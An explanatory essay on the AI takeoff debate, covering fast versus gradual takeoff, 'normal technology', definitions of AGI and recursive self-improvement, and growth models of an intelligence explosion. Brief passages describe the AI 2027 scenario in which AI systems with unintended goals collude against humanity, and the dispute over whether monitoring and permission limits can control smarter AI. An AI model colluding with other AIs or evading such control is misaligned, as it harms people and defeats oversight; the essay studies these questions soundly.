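# Can people who disagree about AI takeoff and AI capability reach agreement? The methods and their results

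## What the two sides disagree about

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence (AI) goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Researchers disagree about how long it would last, and some doubt that it will happen at all. It would end in superintelligence, which is AI much more capable than the best humans at virtually every mental task. Most people who expect superintelligence soon expect it to come from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their successors and each generation speeds up the next. An intelligence explosion is recursive self-improvement strong enough to keep progress accelerating.

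Broadly, one side expects AI to take over its own development and soon far exceed human ability. The other expects slow change, hard limits or both. People on the same side also disagree with each other, and some of the longest arguments have been between people who share most of their worries.

What people should do now depends partly on who is right. In a fast takeoff, safety methods have to be ready before anyone can try them on the systems that matter. A slow takeoff leaves time to test weaker systems first and to get governments involved, so political groundwork is worth more. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander drew this contrast in 2022 on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

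### Fast and gradual takeoff

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for two decades that advanced AI will probably destroy humanity, holds the strongest version of the fast-takeoff view. In 2008 he debated the economist Robin Hanson, who expected AI to arrive as industry did, one invention after another over decades or longer. Yudkowsky thought AI would go from human-like to superintelligent in a few hours to a few years.

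Yudkowsky's main reason is feedback, in which AIs do the research that improves AI. Humans working at human speed produced past trends, such as the doubling of transistor density every year and a half. A mind running a million times faster would do a year of thinking in 31 seconds, and he sees no reason why the old trend should hold once such minds do the research. He also thinks that intelligence can cross thresholds. The number of neurons roughly quadrupled from rhesus monkey to chimpanzee and again from chimpanzee to human, but only the second increase led to mathematics and nuclear weapons.

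Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and helped invent the technique of training chatbots on human ratings, shares the fear that AI could slip out of human control but disagreed about the speed of takeoff. He argued in 2018 that before anyone can build a machine that transforms the world, someone will be able to build a slightly worse one that is already very valuable. He predicted that world output, which now doubles about every 25 years, will double over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. He was not much persuaded by the chimpanzee example. He argued that evolution never selected chimpanzees for science or technology, so those abilities could improve suddenly once selection favored them, whereas AI companies constantly look for useful abilities and will not miss such easy gains.

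Christiano and Yudkowsky both start from the idea that AI can improve AI, which can then make further improvements. Christiano expects AI that is mediocre at this to come before AI that is great at it, so that progress accelerates in steps. Yudkowsky compared the process to a nuclear chain reaction, which dies out if each neutron releases 0.999 more on average but keeps growing if each releases 1.001. Because such a small change can produce a completely different outcome, he argued, the mediocre self-improver might precede the great one by a month, or by an hour. Alexander found the comparison confusing because he saw nothing in AI research that corresponds to the loss of neutrons. In his account, each improvement makes the AI better at finding the next one but also uses up one of the easier improvements, and an explosion requires the first effect to outweigh the second.

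The most detailed fast-takeoff story is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published in April 2025 with Alexander, the forecaster Eli Lifland and others. In it, a leading American company builds AI agents that write code better than any human programmer, then sets them to AI research, and superintelligence follows within about a year. The story has two endings. In the bad one, the United States and China each rely on AI systems for defence against the other, but the systems have goals their makers didn't intend and strike a deal with each other at humanity's expense. In the other, the developers slow down in time to keep control. The scenario follows a single timeline, but in 2025 Kokotajlo and his co-authors also gave a range, expecting the self-improvement loop to begin within two to ten years. Lifland discussed the steps from superhuman coders to superintelligence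 again in episode *50* of AXRP (2026), a podcast on AI risk.

A "gradual" takeoff has never meant a distant or safe one. Christiano himself gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three in 2022. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026) reports that by November 2026 Christiano saw one chance in three that within a year, if nobody slowed down, there could be a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government. This is a more alarming forecast, about a different event. In lectures the same month, which 80,000 Hours published as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), he gave roughly even odds of an AI takeover if developers build as fast as they can. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), remarked that except for the timing, this was close to what Christiano might have said in 2016. But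 a superintelligence in 2027 would leave little time for a four-year doubling of the world economy to come first, so if the early date proves right, Christiano's old test may well favor Yudkowsky.

### Normal technology and limited capability

The best-known statement from the other side is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed nearly everything, but slowly. They expect AI's large economic and social effects to unfold over decades.

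Narayanan's slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, list four stages in bringing a technology from the laboratory into use. Researchers invent methods, such as large language models. Companies turn the methods into products, such as a code editor. Individuals start using the products, and finally organisations, laws and habits adapt. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that each stage has its own speed limit and that a better model raises only the first. Their example is air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology although everyone can see that the delay does harm.

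This makes their thesis less sceptical about the technology than readers often assume. When GPT-5 disappointed many people in 2025, the two authors told new admirers that they had misunderstood. They said that AI's effects would be slow even if capabilities kept advancing rapidly, and that a breakthrough therefore would not count against their thesis. Their position is consistent, but it means that most news about AI models cannot test it, although evidence about how people use AI can. They also warn policymakers that drastic measures against a superintelligence would make matters much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

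People who hold the limited-capability view make a claim about the technology itself. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, argues that language models are the wrong route to human-level intelligence, because learning to predict text does not give a system a model of the physical world that it can use for planning. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that neural networks generalise poorly, doing well on cases close to their training data and failing unpredictably on cases further away, so he wants to combine them with explicit symbolic reasoning. Both men object to present methods, but neither thinks human-level AI is impossible in principle.

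Events in 2026 have weakened the strong version of this view, that progress is about to stop. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, lists among the year's results a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, found by a mathematician at Anthropic using the company's model Claude and since verified by others. Mathematics is a favourable case, however, because a computer can check a proof, and most work cannot be checked this way. The sceptics' narrower complaint, that current models lack basic learning abilities and are less productive as a result, has held up better. Patel writes in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that he has argued this for a year and a half, but he still expects superintelligence by 2030.

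### Four questions inside the dispute

Patel's position does not look odd if the dispute is about more than one thing. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report drafted by language models under human direction, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) divide the disagreement into capability, takeoff and diffusion through society. They find that differing definitions explain only part of it, since people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions. Williams instead divides the dispute into whether self-improvement, superintelligence and the transformation of society are imminent.

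These divisions suggest four questions. The first, which Yudkowsky and Christiano argued about, is how fast capability grows. The second is whether it has a ceiling near human level, which is a separate question because progress at any speed could stop there or continue. The third is whether skill at AI research transfers to other work. AI research happens largely on computers, where many experiments give an answer quickly, so a system could become superb at it and remain poor at running a clinical trial or reorganising a ministry. The fourth is how soon society would adopt such systems, since even one with all of these skills would change little outside the laboratory until then.

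| View | How fast does capability grow? | Is there a ceiling near human level? | Does skill at AI research carry over to other work? | How quickly does society adopt AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast takeoff | Years of progress in months or less, once AI automates AI research | No | Yes, because general intelligence applies everywhere | Slowly in places, but a few powerful early users are enough |
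| Gradual takeoff | Continuously, with visible steps, and very fast by historical standards | No | Yes | Fast enough for large economic effects before superintelligence |
| Normal technology | Perhaps rapidly, without a runaway loop to superintelligence | In many real-world tasks, yes | Only in part, because much knowledge requires slow experiments in the world | Over decades |
| Limited capability | Present methods run into diminishing returns | For present methods, yes, and below general human ability | No, because skills transfer poorly beyond the training data | No shared position |

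The fast-takeoff view allows for continuous progress. The *AI 2027* team say their model contains only fast-growing curves, with no discontinuities, and they compare the result to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but too steep to ski. The ceiling in the normal-technology row is also higher than it may sound. Narayanan has described a foreseeable future in which chief executives could hand most big decisions to an AI adviser. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that such a system would already be close to general human intelligence.

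On transfer, Yudkowsky argues that the brain evolution shaped for chipping handaxes turned out to be general enough to build nuclear plants. Christiano reaches a similar conclusion about AI. He told Patel that a system trained entirely inside a data centre could still have abilities that leave humans little chance of competing with it. Narayanan and Kapoor point to drug testing and economic policy, where they say learning something new means experimenting on people, and societies will not and should not let AI developers scale up those experiments quickly.

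In a conversation that Patel recounts in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Kokotajlo and the researcher Ege Erdil agree that human level is not a ceiling for AI but disagree about how fast AI will advance. They discussed at length how AIs that far exceed humans in number and cognitive power would treat them. Kokotajlo puts the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert at above 50 per cent, while Erdil puts it at about 20 per cent. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, and Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. Patel had planned a debate and was surprised by how much they agreed on, including the need for a serious plan.

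### Alexander's objections and the replies

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), by Alexander and his co-authors, answered the normal-technology essay. Narayanan and Kapoor replied later that year with a guide to their position in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They declined to respond point by point because they thought Alexander had mostly talked past them, but they addressed several of his arguments.

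The first disagreement is about adoption. The essay drew on areas such as criminal risk prediction and hospital software, where institutions still use decades-old statistical methods. Alexander's team replied that the boldest users determine how fast AI spreads, and that people have adopted it without waiting for cautious institutions. They cited a study in which 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that deployment is not the same as diffusion, because a product can reach hundreds of millions of people at once and change little of what they do. Almost a year after ChatGPT gained "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1 per cent of users used them on a given day. About 12 per cent of doctors reported in 2024 that they asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, compared with 11 per cent the year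 before. The two sides' figures measure different things, so neither set refutes the other, and both are too old to describe adoption now.

Alexander's stronger argument, which doesn't rely on a survey, is that the *AI 2027* scenario depends on adoption by three groups: AI companies, governments and militaries. The companies face little regulation and already use their own newest models. Slow adoption by hospitals would not delay an intelligence explosion inside an AI lab, but it could delay the effects on patients, which are the part Narayanan and Kapoor care about.

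The two teams also disagree about how far AI can surpass people. Narayanan and Kapoor consider superintelligence, as its proponents usually describe it, an incoherent idea. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained human teams at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests, because they think human performance at both is already near the limit that chance allows. Alexander accepts that such limits exist but sees no reason why they should be at the human level. He argues that evolution did not select people for forecasting tournaments, and that in many fields a later genius or a better tool has beaten the previous best. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that he takes "human" to mean biological, while they count tools, including AI, as part of human ability, so progress in AI can improve both sides of the comparison. But AI alone could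 hardly outperform people who may use any AI they like. The original prediction allows the human teams only "simple automated tools", so it can still be tested.

The two sides also disagree about safety. Narayanan and Kapoor think that people can control advanced AI by monitoring it, auditing it and restricting its permissions, without first solving alignment, the problem of giving AI the goals its makers intend. Such control does not seem particularly hard to them. Alexander's team think it is useful in the early stage, when AI is close to human level, but expect it to fail against anything much smarter, much as a good password protects against a petty criminal but not a foreign intelligence service. They also object to setting catastrophic misalignment apart as a "speculative" risk. They point out that a global pandemic was speculative in the same sense in early 2020, and that waiting for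 certainty was a mistake. Still, Alexander's team called Narayanan and Kapoor "75% allies", and members of both camps later wrote a joint essay.

Alexander's team see speed limits as the key disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor had written that self-driving cars took more than two decades because safety limited how much each round of testing could expand. Alexander's team replied that a teenager learns to drive in a few months. They think the obstacle is data efficiency, meaning how much a system learns from a given amount of experience, and that AI can raise it by helping to build its successors. A reader commented under the post that learner drivers may be quick because of ready-made circuits in the brain, which AI developers cannot simply copy. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that recursive self-improvement (RSI) would not produce superintelligence, because the bottlenecks to building and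 deploying powerful systems lie outside the systems and a better technical design does not remove them. They said RSI is therefore not a crux for them (a question whose answer would substantially change their view). Yet in a footnote to the same reply, they concede that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely "if RSI is achieved".

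## Agreeing on what the words mean

Narayanan and Kapoor's concession is useful only if both sides could recognise recursive self-improvement. By late 2026 people were using that phrase, and others, to mean quite different things. In November Lifland wrote that he feared humanity might lose control of its future within three to twelve months. Mowshowitz quotes the confused replies in a survey of the month's forecasts. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" observed that some people use "losing control" as a euphemism for human extinction, while others mean something milder and more gradual. Two readers could therefore argue about Lifland's fear while having different events in mind.

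### Turning a claim into a question

The remedy is to restate a vague claim, such as "AI progress will explode", as a question that observers can later settle. This is called operationalisation, and it requires choosing something to observe, a threshold, a date and a judge.

A person who says this might be thinking of world output, AI companies' revenue or what the best models can do. For the last of these, one possible measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests into a single number. People would still have to agree on which models count. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz notes that someone who looks only at Anthropic's public models can argue that the pace has not changed, apart from one jump. That reading does not hold once the company's unreleased models are included.

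The threshold has to separate an explosion from progress that is merely fast. Some forecasters use a threefold acceleration, so the question could be whether the index will rise, within some twelve-month period, by at least three times as much as it rose in 2025. The question also needs a deadline, say the end of 2028, because without one the claim can never turn out false.

The choice of judge can change the answer to a question. In November 2026 Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration in its own safety policy. Ajeya Cotra works at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems and had just studied Anthropic from the inside. She read the policy alongside her colleagues' report and thought the company had already crossed the threshold. A good question therefore names its judge in advance. It also includes instructions for the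 judge in case Epoch stops publishing the index.

The finished question is clumsy, but two people can assign probabilities to it and find out who was closer. The answer could still be yes because companies spent far more on computing power, even if AI contributed nothing to its own improvement. Someone whose claim was about AI improving AI would need to add a clause about causes, which is much harder to judge. The answer could also be no because governments intervened, so many forecasters make their predictions conditional on nobody deliberately slowing AI down.

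What is easy to measure is sometimes only loosely connected to what people care about. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, forecast the arrival of an "Automated Coder", an AI so good that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. They had been basing this forecast on METR's time horizon, which is the length of task an AI system can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. They admitted they do not know what time horizon an Automated Coder would have, or even whether any finite time horizon would be enough.

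### Three ways to time a takeoff

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoff by how long it takes to get from the first human-level AI to superintelligence. He called it fast if it takes minutes, hours or days, moderate if it takes months or years, and slow if it takes decades or longer. Christiano's test, described above, instead compares successive doublings of world output. In a 2023 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson measured the time from when AI could readily do 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, to when it could do all of them. His median estimate was about three years.

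Under these definitions, the same future can count as both a fast and a slow takeoff. Suppose AI can do a fifth of cognitive work at the start of 2029, and this share climbs to 100% by the end of 2036. A week later, AI is superintelligent. As businesses adopt AI, the world economy doubles between the start of 2033 and the end of 2036, then doubles again in 2037. Bostrom would call this takeoff fast, since AI went from human level to superintelligence in a week. By Christiano's test it is slow, because the economy doubled over four years before it doubled in one. By Davidson's measure it took eight years, well over twice his median estimate.

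Now suppose regulators had kept AI out of most industries until the end of 2036. The machines are the same, so Bostrom's and Davidson's answers do not change. But the four-year doubling never happens, so Christiano's test gives "fast", because it measures how quickly society adopts AI as well as how quickly AI improves.

Yudkowsky objected to the test on roughly these grounds in an online debate with Christiano (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021). He expected world output to keep growing at about 5 per cent a year until AI suddenly killed everyone. He was happy to predict that no four-year doubling would come before the first one-year doubling, provided that an AI consuming the solar system in a few days counted as the one-year doubling. He thought output tends to stay on its trend because bureaucracy limits growth more than technology does. People could already design a vaccine in a day, he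 said, and spent the rest of the time getting it through the bureaucracy.

Part of the argument between Christiano and Yudkowsky was only about words. Christiano had written that a slow takeoff means AI has a larger effect on the world sooner, and Yudkowsky called the phrasing disingenuous. Christiano meant sooner relative to the arrival of superintelligence. Yudkowsky was counting from 2021, and people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect the large effects to come later by the calendar, which can be true even if Christiano's statement is too. They did disagree about whether weaker AI will transform the economy before a dangerous AI exists.

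### Five targets called AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has even more definitions than takeoff. The most useful one for this dispute comes from people on opposite sides of it. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk in 2025, three *AI 2027* authors agreed with Narayanan and Kapoor on a definition of "strong AGI", with "humans in the cloud" as shorthand. It is AI that can learn, adapt, act on its own and coordinate at least as well as top humans, and can do virtually everything they do, faster and more cheaply.

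*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and many co-authors, sets a lower standard, that of a well-educated adult. It takes ten broad mental abilities from psychologists' research on human intelligence and weights them equally. GPT-5 scored 57 per cent overall and zero for storing long-term memories. Marcus and several people who fear that powerful AI is close could all sign the paper because its definition doesn't include a date for when AGI will arrive.

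Two well-known questions on the forecasting site Metaculus (2020) do ask for dates. The easier one, about "weakly general" AI, requires a single system that can pass a modest Turing test (a chat in which judges try to tell machine from human), answer a set of language puzzles, do well on a school mathematics exam and learn an old Atari game. The harder question includes a two-hour Turing test in which the judges try to unmask the machine, according to the rules reproduced in Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*. It also requires a robot that can assemble a complicated model car.

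Such lists are concrete, but they can stop matching the idea behind them. The easier question refers to a Turing-test prize that is no longer run. Its median date moved later, from 11 April 2028 in a copy that Longterm Wiki kept from spring 2026 to 23 August 2028 in July, even though progress was rapid in those months. Forecasters may partly be predicting whether anyone will run the tests. The harder question could have the opposite problem, that a system could meet its criteria without being AGI. In a small play-money market, Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, traders gave a 76 per cent chance that the market's creator would not call the system that meets the criteria AGI. The market has too few traders for that number to mean much, but the worry is reasonable.

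The Forecasting Research Institute surveys AI experts and superforecasters (generalists whose forecasts have been unusually accurate). Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) leaves robots out of the definition of AGI, but requires AGI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, prefers milestones tied to research. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) say a Superhuman AI Researcher exists, roughly, once a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Their later milestone, Top-Expert-Dominating AI, beats top experts at virtually every task.

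| Target | Who forecast it, and when | Median date | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI Researcher | Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | No single median; 35 to 65 per cent chance before 2028 | Presumably the same |
| Weakly general AI | Metaculus users, July 2026 | August 2028 | None |
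| General AI, including a robot | Metaculus users, July 2026 | October 2032 | None |
| Strong AGI | Three *AI 2027* authors, 2025 | 2030, 2033 and 2035 | None stated |
| Better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Forecasting Research Institute panel, April to May 2026 | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters) | AGI arrives before 2100 |

The condition in the last row makes the panel look less sceptical than it is. The median panellist gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If half of that probability falls before 2050, the chance of AGI by then is about 40 per cent. The panel also answered half a year before METR's study of Anthropic, which heavily influenced the AI Futures Project's forecast.

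### How much of the spread comes from definitions

Similar people answer both Metaculus questions, so comparing their answers roughly isolates the effect of the definition. Their median date for the harder target is about four years later than for the easier one. The joint essay instead compares different people using one definition. Kokotajlo's median for strong AGI was 2030. Narayanan and Kapoor gave no date, but they expected humans to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least another 50 years, so strong AGI could hardly arrive before about 2075. That puts the two sides about 45 years apart under the same definition.

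A comparison between the AI Futures Project and the Forecasting Research Institute also suggests that definitions are not the main cause of the spread in forecasts. If they were, the harder target should have the later date. The AI Futures Project's target, beating top experts, is if anything harder than the Institute's, which is beating a professional at the 90th percentile. Yet Lifland and his co-authors at the AI Futures Project give their target a substantial chance of being met before 2028, about two decades before the Institute's panel's median date for the easier one.

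The 69-year gap between two forecasts in a 2023 survey, which Sarma and colleagues discuss, looks more like a sign that respondents had no settled view than like the effect of two well-understood definitions. Researchers asked thousands of AI specialists when machines would outperform humans at every task, and the median answer was 2047. For the full automation of labour, it was 2116. Sarma and colleagues attribute the later date to the economic deployment that full automation also requires. However, the questionnaire told respondents in both cases to consider what would be feasible, not what society would adopt. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so machines that could do every task could do every job, and the two dates ought to be close. Even different phrasings of the same definition moved answers by 10 to 15 years.

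How much a definition matters also depends on what a person believes about AI. Mowshowitz expects a Superhuman AI Researcher to lead quickly to AI that surpasses people at nearly everything, so it makes little difference to him which of the two a forecast is about. Someone who thinks most knowledge comes from slow experiments in the world could expect the two to arrive decades apart.

### Whether a laboratory test could settle it

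Narayanan and Kapoor have a more basic objection to all these targets. They think AGI is a property of a system and its environment together. Whether an AI can do a job depends on the model, but also on the records it can see, the people who correct it and the consequences of its mistakes. If they are right, no developer could establish that it had built AGI by testing a model in the laboratory. They also claim that developers would need a feedback loop with the real world to build such a system, and that this loop would limit the pace of development.

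Evidence from inside AI companies gives the first claim some support. The writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares forecasts based on standard tests with data on how OpenAI and Google staff use AI. He finds that AI handles much shorter tasks in real work than the tests had suggested. He argues that test designers favour tasks that a computer can mark, which are tidier than most work. This shows that existing tests exaggerate how well AI handles real work, but a different kind of test might still measure it accurately.

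The *AI 2027* authors accept that there is an important gap between test scores and usefulness, but they think it is smaller than Narayanan and Kapoor do. They treat some tests of AI research skill as good evidence of how close AI research is to being automated. Their definition of strong AGI also offers a reply, because it requires a system to learn and adapt as well as top humans. A capable new employee can become useful in an unfamiliar office within months. An AI with the same ability could do this in one workplace after another, and examiners could test for it by placing the system in workplaces it has never seen. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept such a trial, since it takes place in the real world. They would still doubt that anyone can build a system that passes it without years of real-world feedback. One reader of the joint essay questioned this doubt, on the grounds that sensors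 and deployed AI systems already supply an enormous amount of such feedback.

### What counts as recursive self-improvement

In late 2026 the argument over definitions moved to recursive self-improvement. METR had estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and people disagreed about whether this was the recursive self-improvement they had been warned about.

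Anthropic defines recursive self-improvement strictly, as an AI system capable of "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor" (quoted in Harvard Gazette, *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?*, 2026). No publicly known system had met that standard by October, when *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) found that no disclosed system designs its successors or sets its own research agenda. Trishan Panch, who teaches at Harvard's school of public health, gave a looser definition in the Greek newspaper Ta Nea (*Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, 2026). It requires only that an AI system help design, train or improve a better one, which then helps with the next. By that definition recursive self-improvement is already happening, because AI companies use their systems this way every day.

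The two meanings are easy to confuse. The strict definition is about autonomy, and a company can double its pace while people still direct the work. Yet Woodhouse, in *The Intelligence Explosion is Coming*, concluded from the doubled pace that Anthropic had largely met its own definition.

Dean Ball, a policy writer who works at OpenAI, proposed the terms "weak recursion" and "strong recursion" in Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*. Weak recursion means that a technology is a key input in making more and better versions of itself, as when smiths used iron tools to make iron or railways carried the materials for new track. Strong recursion means that the technology plans and carries out the development of its successor by itself, which he says has never happened. He saw ample evidence of weak recursion at Anthropic and almost none of strong recursion. METR had measured progress on well-specified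 tasks, and he suspected that people usually specified them.

Ball wants laws to keep humans in control of AI companies, but he fears that alarm about recursion in general will lead governments to ban the ordinary use of AI to improve AI. What a rule covers depends on its wording. Ta Nea reports that Anthropic will wait two weeks before it uses any new advanced model to build successors, although its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had suggested 60 to 90 days. The wait covers much of what the company does with AI if correcting a line of training code counts as building a successor, but it may never apply if only a fully autonomous project counts.

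Many possible cases fall between his two categories, though. For example, an AI might do nearly all the research while a few people approve its plans without fully understanding them. Mowshowitz says that recursive self-improvement has no single starting moment, but that we can still speak of a point at which it has clearly begun, when people are less and less involved and each advance speeds up the next. A preprint described in Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* offers a scale instead. At Level 1 people lead development, and at the higher levels AI finds its own weaknesses and eventually improves the way it improves itself. Peter Bentley, a computer scientist at University College London, told Live Science that real self-improvement would also require an AI to enhance its hardware and test itself exhaustively in the real world.

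In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) asks what the "self" is. If it is the model alone, then a model that writes code for Anthropic's engineers is not improving itself, because the engineers choose the goals and judge the results. If it is the whole company, including its staff and chips, then every successful company improves itself. The word "improvement" has a similar problem. Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain told the Harvard Gazette that each AI might revise the definition of "better" that its successor has to meet. An outside judge would then need a separate, fixed standard.

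### What is left to argue about

One way to find out whether a dispute is merely verbal is to ban the disputed word and see whether any disagreement remains. Without the phrase "recursive self-improvement", Ball and Mowshowitz agree about a good deal. Both think that AI is speeding up AI research and that the next year could bring faster gains than any before it. Their most striking difference is that Ball says there is almost no evidence that AI is running its own development now, while Mowshowitz puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent. These claims are compatible, because one is about the present and the other is about the future. To find out whether they disagree about the future, someone would have to ask Ball for a probability on the same event.

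Kokotajlo and Narayanan, by contrast, would still disagree without the word "AGI" about whether an AI trained mostly in data centres could soon learn an unfamiliar job as well as a capable person does. Changing the wording won't settle this, but both can now see that they disagree about how machines learn, and they can look for evidence.

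## Why the same evidence supports opposite forecasts

People drew opposite conclusions from METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Ball reports in Hyperdimensional that some prominent members of the AI safety community said the finding made them feel physically ill. Others, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind employees speaking in a personal capacity, objected that Anthropic had blacked out too much of the data, or that its spending on computing power was growing even faster than its models' abilities. Robin Hanson's *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?* (2026) lists other possible explanations, including that the doubling might be a one-time jump or that the company might have optimised for the scores METR looked at.

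People can reach these conclusions without ignoring the evidence because they have different models of how research effort turns into progress. The pace of progress can double in all of the main models.

### Research that feeds on its own output

The mathematician I. J. Good argued in the 1960s that a machine smarter than any human could design even better machines, and that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. In *Intelligence explosion microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) noted that hardly anyone had tried to formalize this claim. He thought the key issue was the return on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much an AI gains by using its intelligence to improve itself.

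Economists have a model that fits the problem. In 1995 Charles Jones described innovation as depending on how many researchers there are and on how much they have already discovered. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply his model to AI. A simple version is:

growth rate of A = A^(−b) × L^k

A is the quality of AI software. If A doubles, developers need half as much computing power to train a model of the same ability. L is research effort. The exponent b measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If b is 1, the same researchers make progress half as fast once the software is twice as good. The exponent k measures the return to effort. If k is 1, twice the effort doubles the growth rate. If k is lower, some of the extra effort is wasted, perhaps because researchers duplicate each other's work.

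Ideas get harder to find in most industries. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found that research productivity was falling in more than 85 per cent of the firms studied, by about 10 per cent a year on average. Companies have kept progress steady by hiring more researchers.

If AI does all the research, L rises in proportion to A, because better software lets the same chips run more or better AI researchers. Replacing L with A gives a growth rate of A^(k−b). Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on whether k is larger than b, so economists often use the ratio r = k/b, which is roughly the number of times software quality doubles when research effort doubles. If r is above 1, doubling effort more than doubles software quality, which then more than doubles effort, and progress accelerates. If r is below 1, each round brings a smaller gain than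 the last, and progress slows.

For example, suppose b is 1 and the first doubling of A takes six months. If k is 1.2, each doubling raises the growth rate by a factor of 2^0.2, or about 1.15, so the next doubling takes 0.87 times as long. Ten doublings, which improve the software about a thousandfold, take just under three years. If k is 0.8, each doubling takes about 1.15 times as long as the last, and ten doublings take about ten years.

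With k at 1.2, the doubling times shrink so fast that even infinitely many of them add up to less than four years. Software can't become infinitely good in four years, so something outside the equation would have to stop the process. With k at 0.8, each doubling takes longer than the last, but progress never stops. People who predict that self-improvement will "fizzle" could therefore be right, and software could still become a thousand times better within a decade or so.

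The two cases also look much the same at first. After one year the software is about 4.5 times better if progress is accelerating and 3.7 times better if it is fading. Nobody could tell the two apart that early, because the estimates Cunningham and colleagues collect of how fast algorithms have been improving range from 1.5 to 10 times a year. After two years the software is 38 times better if progress is accelerating and 10 times better if it is fading. The difference would then be easy to see, but the software would already have improved by that much.

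### Computing power and other bottlenecks

Most importantly, the equation omits computing power. Researchers need chips to run the experiments that test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90 per cent of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and 10 per cent to the final training of its models. If AI multiplies the number of researchers but not the number of chips, most of the new researchers may have to wait for chips to run their experiments.

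How much this matters depends on whether researchers and chips are complements or substitutes. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, explain that if they are complements, self-improvement stalls for lack of chips even if the supply of AI researchers grows rapidly. But they could be substitutes, since researchers with more time to think can design experiments more carefully and run fewer of them. Whitfill and Wu tried to determine which is true from changes in the relative price of researchers and chips, but their results were inconclusive.

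In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) offer a different reply. Better algorithms have reduced the compute needed for experiments and training runs, so a fixed stock of chips could run more and more of them.

There is some evidence that better algorithms would not be enough for an intelligence explosion. One study that Cunningham and colleagues discuss found that algorithms for the first stage of training improved by a factor of 2.5 a year for the largest models but only 1.5 for small ones. This could mean that new algorithms help mainly when developers also have more computing power. If so, automated researchers would soon find methods that nobody has the chips to use. Or it could mean that researchers looked for algorithms suited to large models because they expected to have more chips every year. If the supply of chips had been fixed,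 they might have found different algorithms. Both explanations fit the data, but they have opposite implications for an intelligence explosion.

Amdahl's law, a formula from computer science, describes bottlenecks more generally. If a share p of some work becomes s times faster and the rest stays as it was, then:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose AI does 90 per cent of AI research 1,000 times faster. Research as a whole then runs only about 10 times faster, because the other 10 per cent takes as long as before. At 95 per cent the speed-up is about 20, at 99 per cent about 90, and at 100 per cent it is 1,000, so most of the benefit comes from automating the last tenth. Someone who expects AI to learn those tasks soon will forecast a further hundredfold speed-up, while someone who thinks those tasks will still need people will conclude that research is already near its maximum speed.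 We can't tell which of them is right from how well AI does the first 90 per cent.

The formula assumes that the remaining work stays the same. But companies might find ways to avoid some of it, for example by replacing experiments with careful thinking, and new work could also appear.

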